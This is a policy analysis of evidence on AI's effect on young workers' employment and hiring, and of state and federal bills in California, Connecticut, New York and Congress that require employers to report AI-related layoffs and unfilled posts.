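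Federal rules require states to keep wage records confidential, although officials can use them for their public duties. The Census Bureau combines the states' records into statistics on hiring and departures by industry, state and age. The statistics take time to appear, so a 2026 study that used them could follow young workers only to the middle of 2025.

### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

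Private payroll records are available sooner and include occupations. ADP, a payroll company, serves about one in six US workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update*. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known study of AI and employment, uses ADP data to compare people of the same age in occupations with more and less AI exposure. An August 2026 revision includes data through June.

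The researchers ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could speed up and divided them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other groups. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in data through July 2025.

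*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the revision, reports that experienced workers had no comparable gap. The losses among young people occurred mainly in occupations where AI tends to take over tasks. Employment was flat or rising where people use AI more to assist their work. Young people also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on practice and mentoring. This pattern fits the fact that language models are trained largely on text.

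Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, when they allowed for interest rates and remote work, and when they included firms that had joined or left ADP during the period.

They also list serious reasons for caution:

- **Education.** The gap shrinks when they compare workers with similar education. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a general slump in graduate hiring could look like an effect of AI.
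- **Timing.** Some of the differences between the groups began before generative AI came into wide use.
- **Coverage.** The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in education, health care and public administration.
- **Changes within firms.** A firm that cuts all its hiring also hires fewer young people for exposed jobs. Estimates that allow for this point in the same direction, but they now depend more on the researchers' choice of method.

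The last point matters most for a regulator, because a gap between occupations is evidence of substitution by employers only if it also appears within firms after controlling for each firm's performance.

### Fewer hires, few extra departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to reduced hiring of young people and less to departures. Employment in a narrow age group is sensitive to hiring because nobody stays in it for long. A worker hired at 22 leaves the 22-to-25 group at 26, even if they keep the same job. If employers hire fewer young people to replace those who age out, employment at those ages falls quickly even if nobody loses a job.

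Other data also point to a drop in hiring. Kandasamy (2026) reports in *GAGI* that Atkinson and Yamco found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent between November 2022 and December 2025 because people entering the labor market were finding jobs at a lower rate, not because employed workers were laid off. The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* also gave a figure of 13 percent for this age group, so the two may not be separate estimates. The job-finding result adds more than the 13 percent figure, because payroll data cover only people who have been hired.

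*You're (not) Hired*, by Tucker of the Census Bureau, uses government unemployment-insurance wage records to test the pattern, so its results do not depend on which firms buy payroll services from ADP. Tucker divided industries within each state into five groups by AI exposure and followed workers aged 22 to 24. Meng and Chen report that by the second quarter of 2025, these workers' employment in the most exposed group had fallen 12.4 percent relative to the other groups. The study has the same timing problem as the ADP data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, after adjustment, some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT.

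Both studies measure how exposed an occupation or industry is to AI, but they don't identify which employers used it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) came closer to observing employers' decisions by using résumés and job postings to compare firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. According to Meng and Chen, their study found slower hiring of junior workers within adopting firms. Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot addressed the same question with better information about when each firm adopted, and found a 29 percent fall in technical hiring.

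The evidence on adopters is mixed. Meng and Chen cite a study by Baird and colleagues (2026) in which Copilot adoption was associated with more entry-level hiring of software engineers, possibly because growing firms are more likely to buy new tools. Raymond and Dillon avoid that problem by using contract dates, so their result is better evidence of what Copilot caused, although it covers firms of a particular kind and one early coding tool.

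### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

The largest estimate of missing jobs, about 1.5 million, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The report projects the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present. On that trend the country would have about 33.4 million such jobs, but it has about 31.9 million.

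Irwin and Brown report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That fall accounts for nearly half of the shortfall from the earlier trend. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added if the trend had continued. Because nobody held those jobs, their absence could not have produced layoff notices.

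The report's researchers concluded that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." Employment totals alone cannot establish this, since a fall of 700,000 could also come from layoffs, resignations or both. The conclusion is plausible because other evidence, including Tucker's study and the New York Fed's survey of firms, also points to reduced hiring.

The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the choice of trend. The years from 2005 to 2019 include a deep recession and a long recovery, and a different starting year would give a different number. Slower growth in the working-age population would also leave employment below that trend, even without AI.

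According to the report, in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it barely changed. The difference is small. If a fifth of an industry's postings had been entry-level, an 8 percent drop would leave 18.4 percent. The average also includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when employers may have been unusually willing to hire beginners.

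### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

ChatGPT appeared during the fastest rise in US interest rates in decades. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022 and stopped in July 2023, at more than 5 percent. Higher rates discourage investment and hiring, especially at firms that borrow heavily to grow. According to Meng and Chen, Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the 12.4-point fall in young workers' employment to monetary policy. That would leave at least 9 points for other causes.

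Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that interest rates alone cannot explain a gap that kept widening long after rates peaked. In a February 2026 note, they found that, on the measure they used, AI-exposed occupations were no more sensitive to rates than others. Meng and Chen point out that rates could still have had an effect by another route. They also found similar declines among young workers in exposed occupations around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, before generative AI existed. Employers in these fields may cut entry-level hiring first whenever business weakens.

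Over-hiring could produce the same pattern. Many companies, particularly in technology, recruited heavily during the pandemic and needed fewer people afterwards. An employer with too many staff can correct this by not hiring for a few years, which mostly affects young people. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that by November 2022 the position of young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level. It later fell below that level, which over-hiring can explain less easily than the return to normal.

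Offshoring is harder to exclude. An employer that moves junior programming or accounting work to India also keeps its US staff and stops recruiting beginners. US payroll data, wage records and the CPS would all show the drop in US hiring but not the new employees in India. The occupations at risk overlap too, because work done entirely on a computer is easier both to send abroad and to give to an AI system. The Stanford test for remote work partly addresses this, since jobs that people can do from home can often be done from another country, but it does not measure how many jobs employers actually moved.

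AI and offshoring can also eliminate a US job together. An employer might send work abroad because AI tools let a cheaper team do it well enough. A study that attributed the whole loss to either one would be wrong.

### Studies that find no effect

Most studies of the whole workforce have found no clear relative fall in employment in AI-exposed occupations. Yale's Budget Lab found none in CPS data, and neither did a separate study by Chandar, who co-wrote *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. These results can be compatible with a relative fall among young workers, because those aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and employment of older people in exposed jobs held up.

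Evidence from Denmark more directly challenges the claim that AI is causing job losses. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard used administrative records and found that firms adopting AI did not significantly change their employment. Young Danes in exposed occupations did lose ground, but Meng and Chen report that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged AI use, where one would expect it to be worse if AI were the cause.

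Esposito and Zhang found no difference by AI exposure in jobs created or lost at US workplaces up to the first quarter of 2026. They caution that this result is equally consistent with AI having had no effect and with an effect too gradual to see. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent, but the same improvement spread over seven years produces a dip of only 0.25 percent. They also argue that payroll statistics record lost jobs sooner than new ones, because new work often begins with founders who are not yet on any payroll. A fall in payroll employment could therefore overstate the lasting loss of jobs.

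### How large an effect has to be before the CPS can detect it

Meng and Chen tested these findings against the extreme case in which employers reduce jobs in proportion to all the time that workers save with generative AI. In the surveys they used, workers reported using it for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their total hours. With roughly 160 million people employed, the extreme case would mean about 2 to 3.5 million fewer jobs.

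To check this extreme case against the CPS, Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison of more and less exposed occupations from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in the more exposed group rose by about 1.3 percent relative to the other, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of nearly 8 percent. They derived their upper limit of 0.39 hours lost for each hour of AI use from the bottom of that range. The figure in the extreme case is 0.36, which would have reduced relative employment by about 4.5 percent, within the range.

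The margin of error is about 6 points on either side of the estimate, so researchers could distinguish a relative fall from no change only if the survey recorded a fall of more than about 6 percent. Even if employers had cut jobs to match every hour that AI saved, the cuts would probably not have been detectable in the CPS.

Two other comparisons were no more informative. Meng and Chen's version of Chandar's study could not rule out a loss as large as 0.45, which exceeds the extreme case of 0.35. They also used a separate federal survey of employers to compare growth across 686 occupations between 2022 and 2025. Those data could not rule out losses more than one and a half times as large as the extreme case, and the statistical uncertainty would have to shrink by 51 to 64 percent to rule out the extreme case. Interviewing more households would only partly help, because occupations also grow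 and shrink for reasons unrelated to AI.

Unemployment rates are even less sensitive to job losses from AI. In a study that Meng and Chen discuss, Massenkoff and McCrory could detect a difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers only if it was at least about one percentage point. Most people who lose a job are not unemployed for long. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of lost jobs lead to unemployment and that 45 percent of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month. If job losses had built up steadily over 39 months, fewer than 3 percent of those who had lost jobs would be unemployed in an average month. On those assumptions, AI would have to eliminate about a third of the jobs in the exposed group to produce a one-point difference.

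These calculations rest on strong assumptions, including that people's reports of their AI use apply equally well to the workers in the CPS. Meng and Chen also made several choices after seeing the results, and one variant appeared to exclude the extreme case until they ran more simulations. The 0.39 and 0.36 are so close that a small change in method could reverse the answer. The extreme case should become easier to test as AI use grows, because it would then imply larger job losses. If people save twice as many hours in a few years, the same survey should be enough to exclude the extreme case or confirm a loss.

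Denmark's administrative records cover the population, so the finding of no effect there is more informative than an American one from a household survey. Meng and Chen estimate that the Danish results are consistent with job losses among young workers of up to about a third of the time AI saved, if workers there saved as much time as they reported.

If the Current Population Survey (CPS) shows no effect from AI, officials can conclude only that any effect up to early 2026 was not enormous. This limitation is not evidence that AI has eliminated millions of jobs.

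### California's AI-Unemployment Tracker

California is the first state to use its own unemployment-insurance records to look for AI's effect on the workforce. An executive order in May 2026 gave the state's Employment Development Department 90 days to build a dashboard from those records, according to Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption*. The department and the California Policy Lab, a University of California research center, launched the dashboard on June 25 and update it monthly.

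The tracker uses benefit claims, not wage records. People who file a claim choose their former occupation from a list, and the researchers attach an AI exposure score to it. They classify occupations in the top quarter of scores as high exposure, including software developers and customer service representatives. Truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the bottom quarter.

Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations up to May 2026. Those occupations accounted for 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–19, but the increase was not statistically significant. However, claims from holders of master's degrees and doctorates in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to between 16,000 and 22,000 since mid-2023, according to the California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation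 Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026). Claims from exposed workers also rose in the San Francisco Bay Area and in professional services. In the information sector they rose and then returned to their earlier level.

A technology slump after pandemic over-hiring would affect the same people in the same places, and the researchers do not claim to have separated its effects from those of AI. But they find increases that last into 2025 and 2026 difficult to explain without AI.

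TechInformed's *California launches AI job tracker finds no statewide layoff surge* describes how researchers tested whether the tracker could detect AI layoffs. They examined six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, and looked for unemployment claims after the dates planned in the employers' layoff notices. About 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks, after allowing for normal turnover. The test shows that claims respond to large layoffs, but not that they respond to AI specifically, since any mass layoff would have the same effect. The employers had also already reported these layoffs to the state.

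Notices miss attrition and slower hiring, and claims miss most of both. Claims leave out people who resign and people looking for a first job, who have not earned enough to qualify. The California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* lists other omissions, including self-employed and gig workers and people who find new jobs quickly. The tracker's charts also leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their numbers are too small to show reliable trends, although the data can be downloaded. The charts therefore cannot be used to check the gap that the Stanford researchers found among people aged 22 to 25.

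The tracker's totals also depend on which occupations count as highly exposed to AI. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) gives two counts for September 2026. Averaged over three months, highly exposed occupations accounted for about 49,900 claims a month when exposure is measured by what AI could do, and about 65,300 when it is measured by records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. Both counts fell from the previous month, but they differ by about 15,000 claims solely because of the choice of measure.

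*Who Counts as Exposed* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) explains why no data can settle such choices. The most widely used scores, which the Stanford study and California's first measure share, date from 2023 and give half credit to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. The paper builds a new index from 18,796 combinations of occupation and task. The new index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when both gave those tasks half credit, and more when both gave them none. How much credit to give is a judgment about how soon employers will install the software. A state that used exposure scores to direct retraining money would be making that judgment too, perhaps without realizing it.

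### From a group of workers to one employer

Together, the studies provide fairly good evidence that employment among young people in exposed occupations has weakened since late 2022, mainly because of slower hiring. The evidence that AI caused most of this is less convincing. Even if researchers settled that question, a regulator could not infer from group-level results what a particular employer had done.

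A regulator with only CPS or published payroll statistics could not tell whether every firm in an industry had cut hiring or a few had stopped hiring. Suppose ten insurers each used to hire ten young analysts a year, and together they now hire 80 instead of 100. Every insurer may have cut its intake to eight, or two may have stopped hiring analysts while the other eight carried on as before. A law on hiring cessation would apply only in the second case.

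Each insurer's figures would help, but they would not be enough to identify AI-driven substitution. An insurer that hired eight analysts instead of ten could have had two candidates turn it down, and small numbers vary from year to year for many such reasons. Raymond and Dillon's study averaged out this variation across thousands of firms, but a regulator examining one employer cannot do that. Payroll records also omit the people an employer decided not to hire.

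Wage records could still help a state decide which employers to ask about AI substitution. California's Employment Development Department holds both wage records and unemployment claims, and could look for employers that keep losing staff and hire almost no one. It could start with those in industries where claims from occupations exposed to AI have risen. The list would include companies that had lost customers, moved work abroad or closed a product line, as well as companies that had given the work to AI. To separate them, the state would have to ask each employer who or what now does the work.

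## State laws that require employers to report AI's role

A state has to ask an employer to learn why its staff is shrinking. California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026 that require employers to disclose AI's role when they file a layoff notice. New York's layoff form already has a box for automation, and in June its legislature passed a bill that would require employers to report on AI every year, whether or not they had laid anyone off. By early December there was no report that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed or vetoed it.

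### California adds detail to its layoff notices

California's SB 951 became law on September 30, 2026. It amends the state's layoff-notice law but keeps the existing thresholds, including the minimum of 50 layoffs within 30 days.

The amendment changes what some of those notices must contain. If AI or other automated technology replaced workers and caused the cut "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must also give:

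- the number, occupation and work location of the layoffs substantially due to the technology;
- the job functions that the technology will take over;
- the category or type of AI system or other technology;
- a statement at the top that the notice is for a technology displacement.

The job functions are the most useful item in the California notice. New York's form only requires employers to name the technology, while a California insurer would have to list the tasks it was handing over, such as checking claims against policies. The notice also goes to the workers, who know whether a system can do those tasks. Unlike workers' representatives in the European Union, they have no formal right to comment, but they could complain to the state or to a reporter.

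However, the employer decides whether the new rule applies. If it concludes that AI played no substantial part, it files an ordinary notice and does not have to state that it considered the question. The act doesn't define "substantial part", and it adds no penalty for leaving out the AI details. Workers could argue that a notice without those details is not proper notice, and if a court agreed, the existing remedies of back pay and fines would apply.

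The law also still exempts end-of-project layoffs in film, broadcasting and some construction trades if the employer hired the workers only for that project. A studio that uses an AI system to animate its next film would owe no notice to the animators it does not rehire.

The state's Employment Development Department must publish a summary of the AI notices on its website and a statewide summary every quarter. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, though reports differ on the start date and Newsweek gave July 2027. The act sets no start date and has no urgency clause, and under California's constitution, an ordinary act takes effect on the first January 1 that follows a 90-day period after enactment. Ninety days from September 30 is December 29.

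### What California dropped along the way

SB 951 began as a separate law, the California Worker Technological Displacement Act, with its own threshold. The official digests trace the changes before and after the draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed:

| Version | Notice of layoffs | Notice when hiring stops |
|---|---|---|
| Early draft | 90 days, for 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever is less | If "directly and primarily due to" AI or other automation |
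| Next draft | 60 days, for 25 workers within 30 days | If AI or other automation caused it "in whole" |
| Rewritten as an amendment to the existing law | Existing 60 days and 50 workers, with extra details if AI was a substantial cause | Yes, with a penalty of up to $500 a day |
| Enacted | The same, covering other automated technology as well as AI | None; a state report by January 1, 2028 |

Besides information, the early draft would have given workers displaced by AI the right to bid first for other jobs in the company if their employer had more than 100 workers. Those employers also could not have discharged them during the notice period without reasonable cause.

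The higher threshold matters most for small layoffs. An employer that replaces 30 people with an AI system would have owed notice under the early draft but owes none under the enacted law. The wording on causes, however, became broader. Employers seldom have a single reason for a layoff, so a rule limited to cases that AI caused "in whole" would have excused nearly every employer.

The hiring notice was the most unusual part of the bill because it did not depend on a layoff. Employers would have had to inform the state if they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The last amendment before the bill passed replaced that duty with a report by the Employment Development Department to the legislature.

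The enacted text still defines a "technological cessation in hiring" and, unlike the June draft, applies the term whether or not the total number of positions falls. But the definition only guides the department's report, and no employer duty depends on it.

That report may turn out to be modest. The act lists four possible contents and requires "one or more" of them:

- recommendations for a public notice when employers stop hiring;
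- trends in hiring by occupations' exposure to AI;
- how businesses use AI and what it does to their hiring;
- a summary of existing research.

The department could meet its duty by reviewing the literature, without taking a position on a hiring notice. It already runs a dashboard of unemployment claims by AI exposure, which it could build on. If it recommends a notice on the last permitted day, an ordinary bill passed in 2028 would not take effect until January 2029.

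California probably lost less by dropping the hiring notice than the change suggests. Managers rarely decide never to hire for an occupation again, and one who freezes hiring for a year can truthfully call the freeze temporary and so avoid giving notice. A count of unfilled posts would have been harder to avoid, and New York's bill includes one.

### Connecticut's single question

Section 26 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), a law on AI, requires every employer that serves a federal layoff notice on the state's Labor Department to state whether the layoffs are related to its use of AI or "another technological change". The requirement took effect on October 1, 2026.

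This covers more cases than California's test does, because AI's role need not be substantial. An employer that files a notice also has to answer the question, so a "no" is a statement that the state could later hold against it. In California, an employer may say nothing because AI played no part, because it thought AI's part was too small, or because it didn't know about the amendment.

The act does not require the employer to state how many of the jobs or which tasks AI affected. A factory with a new packing line and an insurer with a new chatbot would both answer yes, unless the Labor Commissioner, who designs the form, separates AI from other technology. Section 26 does not require the employer to tell its workers what it answered, or the department to publish anything.

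As National Law Review reads the law, Connecticut's reporting duty also applies only to job cuts large enough to require notice under the federal Act. An employer that dismisses 300 of the 1,200 people at one site doesn't have to give federal notice, so it doesn't have to answer the AI question. In practice, an employer that breaks the federal law by sending no notice avoids the question too.

Section 26 names no penalty. Other parts of the same law, including the rules on software that helps employers choose whom to hire or dismiss, treat violations as unfair trade practices and let the Attorney General enforce them. An employer will therefore face clearer consequences for hiding that it used AI to choose whom to dismiss than for hiding that it replaced people with AI.

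The legislature seems to have regarded the question as a first step. The same act orders the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy to assess methods for tracking AI-related layoffs and displacement, and AI's possible effect on entry-level jobs. The institute must also recommend what further data the Labor Department should collect. Its report is due on January 1, 2027, when employers will have been answering the new question for at most three months, so it will have to rely on what other states and researchers have learned. It could still recommend adding a question about unfilled posts, which Section 26 does not include.

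### New York's proposed annual report

New York's bill, S8706-B, does not depend on layoff notices. It covers any business operating in the state that employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026). The law firm Thompson Coburn notes in its summary, *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026), that public companies are covered whatever their size.

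By March 1 each year, these businesses would send the state labor department three estimates for the previous calendar year:

- employees displaced, or whose hours the business reduced, because of AI;
- employees hired, or whose hours it increased, because of AI;
- previously filled positions that it decided not to fill because of AI.

Each estimate would cover changes for which AI is responsible "in full or in part". The first would include reductions in hours, which appear in layoff notices only when they are very large. The third would make New York the only state to ask employers directly about attrition.

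The estimates leave out posts that an employer planned but never created, because those were not "previously filled". A growing company that hires fewer people because of AI could therefore report nothing. The bill covers employees, which appears to exclude freelancers. It also counts people who lost their jobs together with people who lost a few hours, so a total of 200 could mean 200 dismissals or 200 employees who now work 38 hours a week instead of 40. The bill does not define "artificial intelligence" or "displaced", or specify whether a national company should count its staff everywhere or only in New York.

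The labor department could fix much of this. The bill directs it to design the forms and lets it add reporting requirements, so it could have employers report dismissals separately from reduced hours and could add the missing definitions.

Senators widened the bill as they revised it. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) reproduces the earlier versions. The first covered only public companies and businesses "resident in the state" with more than 100 employees. The second covered any business operating in the state, and the third lowered the employee threshold to 50. The first version also counted only jobs lost to "increased use" of AI. The bill no longer includes the word "increased", so it also covers a company that uses AI no more than before but needs fewer people because the system has improved.

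A business that fails to report could be fined up to $500 a day. If it corrects the violation within 90 days of the state's notice, the labor commissioner must waive or reduce the penalty. A company that ignored the March deadline until the end of the year would risk a fine of about $150,000, while one that reported only after the state's notice might pay nothing. The department would therefore have to look for missing reports itself. It would also have to judge whether a company's estimate was honest, and the bill gives it no new power to inspect company records.

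The department would publish totals by sector, region and size of business within 120 days of the deadline, which means by late June. If an employer left a post empty in January 2027, the vacancy would appear in the published totals in June 2028. That is much too late to help the people affected, but soon enough to guide a training budget.

### One employer that drops 160 posts

Suppose a company has 600 full-time staff, all with several years' service. In one calendar year it dismisses 60 of them on a single day because an AI system has taken over their work. Another 100 resign or retire during the year, and the company leaves their posts empty because the system does that work too. By December it has 440 staff. Assume it answers every question truthfully.

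What a state would learn depends partly on where the 60 people worked:

| The company's job cuts | California | Connecticut | New York's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 layoffs at a single site of 600 | 60 layoffs, with occupations and tasks | Nothing | 60 people |
| 60 layoffs at one of four sites of 150 | 60 layoffs, with occupations and tasks | "Yes" on a notice for 60 layoffs | 60 people |
| 15 layoffs at each of four sites of 150 | Nothing | Nothing | 60 people |
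| 100 posts left empty as people leave | Nothing | Nothing | 100 posts |

Connecticut learns about layoffs only if they make up at least a third of a site's workforce. It would learn about 60 layoffs at a site of 150, where they are 40 percent of the workforce, but not at a site of 600, where they are 10 percent. California has no percentage test and learns about the layoffs unless the company spreads them out. New York would receive reports of all 160 layoffs in every case, because its bill counts jobs across the whole business over a year.

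New York's layoff form would add little here. Dismissing 60 people at a site of 600 is too small a layoff to require a state notice, so the company would not have to fill out the form or its automation checkbox.

California and Connecticut would learn about the layoffs well before New York. A California notice arrives 60 days ahead and names the site and occupations, so the state has time to offer help. New York's report would arrive the following March, when many of the 60 workers would have found other work or used up their benefits. New York's bill is better for measuring substitution than for responding to it, and a state that wanted to do both would need both advance notices and later reports.

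The comparison becomes harder if AI is only one cause. Suppose the company had also lost a client, and 40 of the 60 layoffs resulted from the lost business and 20 from the AI system. In California, the company would have to decide whether a third of the layoffs makes AI a "substantial" cause. If so, its notice would report 20 layoffs, and if not, the notice would not mention AI. In Connecticut, the company would truthfully answer yes, but because the state does not collect a number, an official might assume all 60 layoffs were related to AI. In New York, the company would report 20.

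Sometimes a single layoff has more than one cause. If the company would have kept all 60 people had it either held on to the client or not bought the AI system, AI was part of the cause of every layoff, and New York's figure would be 60. The three states' totals would therefore measure different things, and nobody could add them up to get a national figure.

### Cost, duplication and confidentiality

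The New York bill's sponsors, Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson, want data that the state can compare from year to year. In a statement from the New York State Senate, they and their union allies, including the Teamsters and the Communications Workers of America, argue that such data would show which industries and regions need retraining. Hinchey fears that AI will eliminate "the first two-thirds of our career pipeline". Because her concern is hiring, the bill's count of unfilled posts serves her purpose best. The sponsors also promise a view of the whole state's economy, which will be harder to provide because businesses with 50 or fewer employees would not report unless they were publicly traded.

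Business groups object first to the burden of reporting. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, a memo on behalf of more than 3,200 members, calls it "operationally impossible" to separate AI's effect from restructuring or changes in the market, and says the state would be fining companies over figures they cannot isolate. *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, from the CHRO Association, a group of human resources chiefs, describes the bill as the most expansive AI workforce disclosure regime in the country and says it is difficult to attribute unfilled posts to AI.

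"Impossible" overstates the difficulty, since the bill requires only estimates, and managers already tell the New York Fed whether AI has led them to hire fewer people. But a number is harder to give than a yes or no. Few companies record why they left a job unfilled, and a company with 51 employees may have no human resources department to start doing so. The memo includes no estimate of the cost of complying, so legislators could not weigh that cost against the value of the data.

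The half of the bill unrelated to jobs is more doubtful. It would require businesses to describe the purposes of their AI use, how humans oversee it, whether it involves sensitive personal data, and how often and for how long they use it. A small company whose staff use chatbots, and whose accounting software has AI built in, could not easily report the frequency and duration of its use. The answers might interest a privacy regulator, but they would reveal little about how many people AI had replaced. Removing these requirements would cut compliance costs considerably and leave the employment data intact.

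The Business Council also called the bill duplicative, mainly because it predicted that Congress would pass an AI law overriding state rules. Within New York, the bill overlaps little with the existing layoff form, which does not cover reduced hours or unfilled posts. Companies that operate in several states have a better complaint. A company that lays people off in both California and Connecticut could truthfully report that AI played no substantial role in the California layoffs and that the Connecticut layoffs were related to AI. It would then have to explain the difference to anyone who compared the two reports.

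The council fears that competitors could learn how companies use AI, even though the department would publish only totals. The risk is limited, but a breakdown by sector, region and size could expose a company that is the only large insurer in its part of the state. The Census Bureau withholds such figures, but the bill doesn't require New York's labor department to do so. The bill also doesn't say whether the public could request individual reports. The state's freedom-of-information law protects trade secrets, but the number of people a company has replaced with AI may not count as one. Adding a sentence to the bill that makes individual reports confidential would answer most of this objection. It would probably also improve the data, since companies would have less reason to understate a number that nobody outside the department will see.

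That reasoning holds only if the number has no other consequences. Another bill, the New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act*, would require certain businesses to assess AI's impact before using it and would impose a tax surcharge on corporations when AI has displaced more than a set number of their employees. A company expecting that tax would have a strong reason to attribute its job cuts to something else, even if it trusted the state to keep its report confidential.

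### Hochul's decision

S8706-B passed the Senate 38 to 22 and the Assembly 105 to 35, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The Senate would need 42 votes to override a veto, four more than the bill received. In July, National Law Review wrote that Hochul had taken no public position and had until the end of the year to decide.

Hochul's record gives both sides some hope. She signed the RAISE Act, a law on AI developers, after negotiating changes that softened it, but she vetoed a health privacy bill that she considered unworkable. In November she vetoed a bill requiring AI systems to warn users that their answers may be wrong. The bill had passed almost unanimously, though technology trade groups had lobbied against it. According to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, she objected to its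 "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". The Business Council has made similar complaints about S8706-B. Hochul was also concerned that the warnings might violate free-speech protections for artistic work, but that concern has no obvious counterpart in a confidential report on staffing.

Hochul could also sign the bill on condition that legislators change it. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she had just acted on a batch of 61 bills and signed at least five of them under such agreements, in which lawmakers promise to pass amendments the following year. The first deadline in S8706-B is an obvious candidate for amendment. If she signs the bill unchanged, it takes effect immediately, and the first reports, covering all of 2026, are due on March 1, 2027. Employers would then have to estimate AI's part in decisions they made in January, five months before the legislature voted.

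## Federal bills on AI job reporting and labor statistics

Three states have written three different questions about AI and layoffs, and most states ask none. Congress could replace the gaps with one national rule, and its members have proposed two kinds. Some bills would make employers report AI's effect on their jobs. Others would have the statistical agencies measure that effect through surveys. By early December 2026 there was no report that either chamber had passed any of the four main ones:

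| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (S. 3108 and H.R. 9352) | Listed companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining every quarter | Senate bill went to committee in November 2025; House version introduced in June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339) | Employers state on a layoff notice when AI was a substantial factor; federal surveys add AI questions | Went to committee in December 2025; Senate hearing in July 2026 |
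| AI DATA Act (S. 4742) | Monthly figures on hiring and departures by occupation; ten years of AI questions in BTOS | Went to committee in June 2026 |
| AWARE Act (H.R. 9381) | Bureau of Labor Statistics collects figures on AI use at work | House committee approved it in June 2026 |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

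### Quarterly counts from listed companies

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would come closest to counting the jobs that AI replaces. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would give the Department of Labor four numbers for its US operations:

- people it laid off because AI had replaced or automated their functions;
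- people it hired because it had adopted AI;
- posts it decided not to fill because AI had taken over their functions;
- people it was retraining because of AI.

Each number would include only cases "substantially due" to AI. The bill doesn't define that phrase or require the department to define it, so each company would apply its own standard unless the department chose to set one.

The duty to report would fall on publicly traded companies of any size and on federal agencies, which the WARN Act exempts. Private companies would be covered later, if at all. The department would have 180 days to write regulations on which of them must report, based on factors such as workforce, revenue and industry. A company that has private shares and files with the SEC only because of its bonds appears to fit neither of the bill's definitions, so it might not have to report.

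The Clarity Act's count of unfilled posts would include jobs lost through attrition, which no federal record now ties to AI. But a post counts only if someone held it at some point in the previous quarter. If a claims handler resigns in May and the insurer decides in August not to replace them, the post goes in the third-quarter report. If the insurer waits until October to decide, it doesn't have to report the post, because nobody held it in the third quarter. Like New York's bill, the Clarity Act leaves out posts that a growing company planned but never created.

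The results would arrive much faster than New York's. Companies would report on January through March by the end of April, and the department would have to publish the results by May 30. The department would also analyze the net effect twice a year. But a company would report only national totals and its industry codes, not sites or occupations, so a state could not tell where the jobs had been.

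It is unclear whether the public would see each company's numbers. The bill would require the department to publish its reports "and the data underlying such reports" on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website, and it requires confidentiality procedures only for private companies, which suggests that listed companies' figures could appear by name. But the department could also collect the numbers through an existing survey, and the statistical agencies promise their respondents confidentiality. Named figures would let officials and workers challenge a company's account, but they would also give the company the same reasons to shade the truth as it has in a press release.

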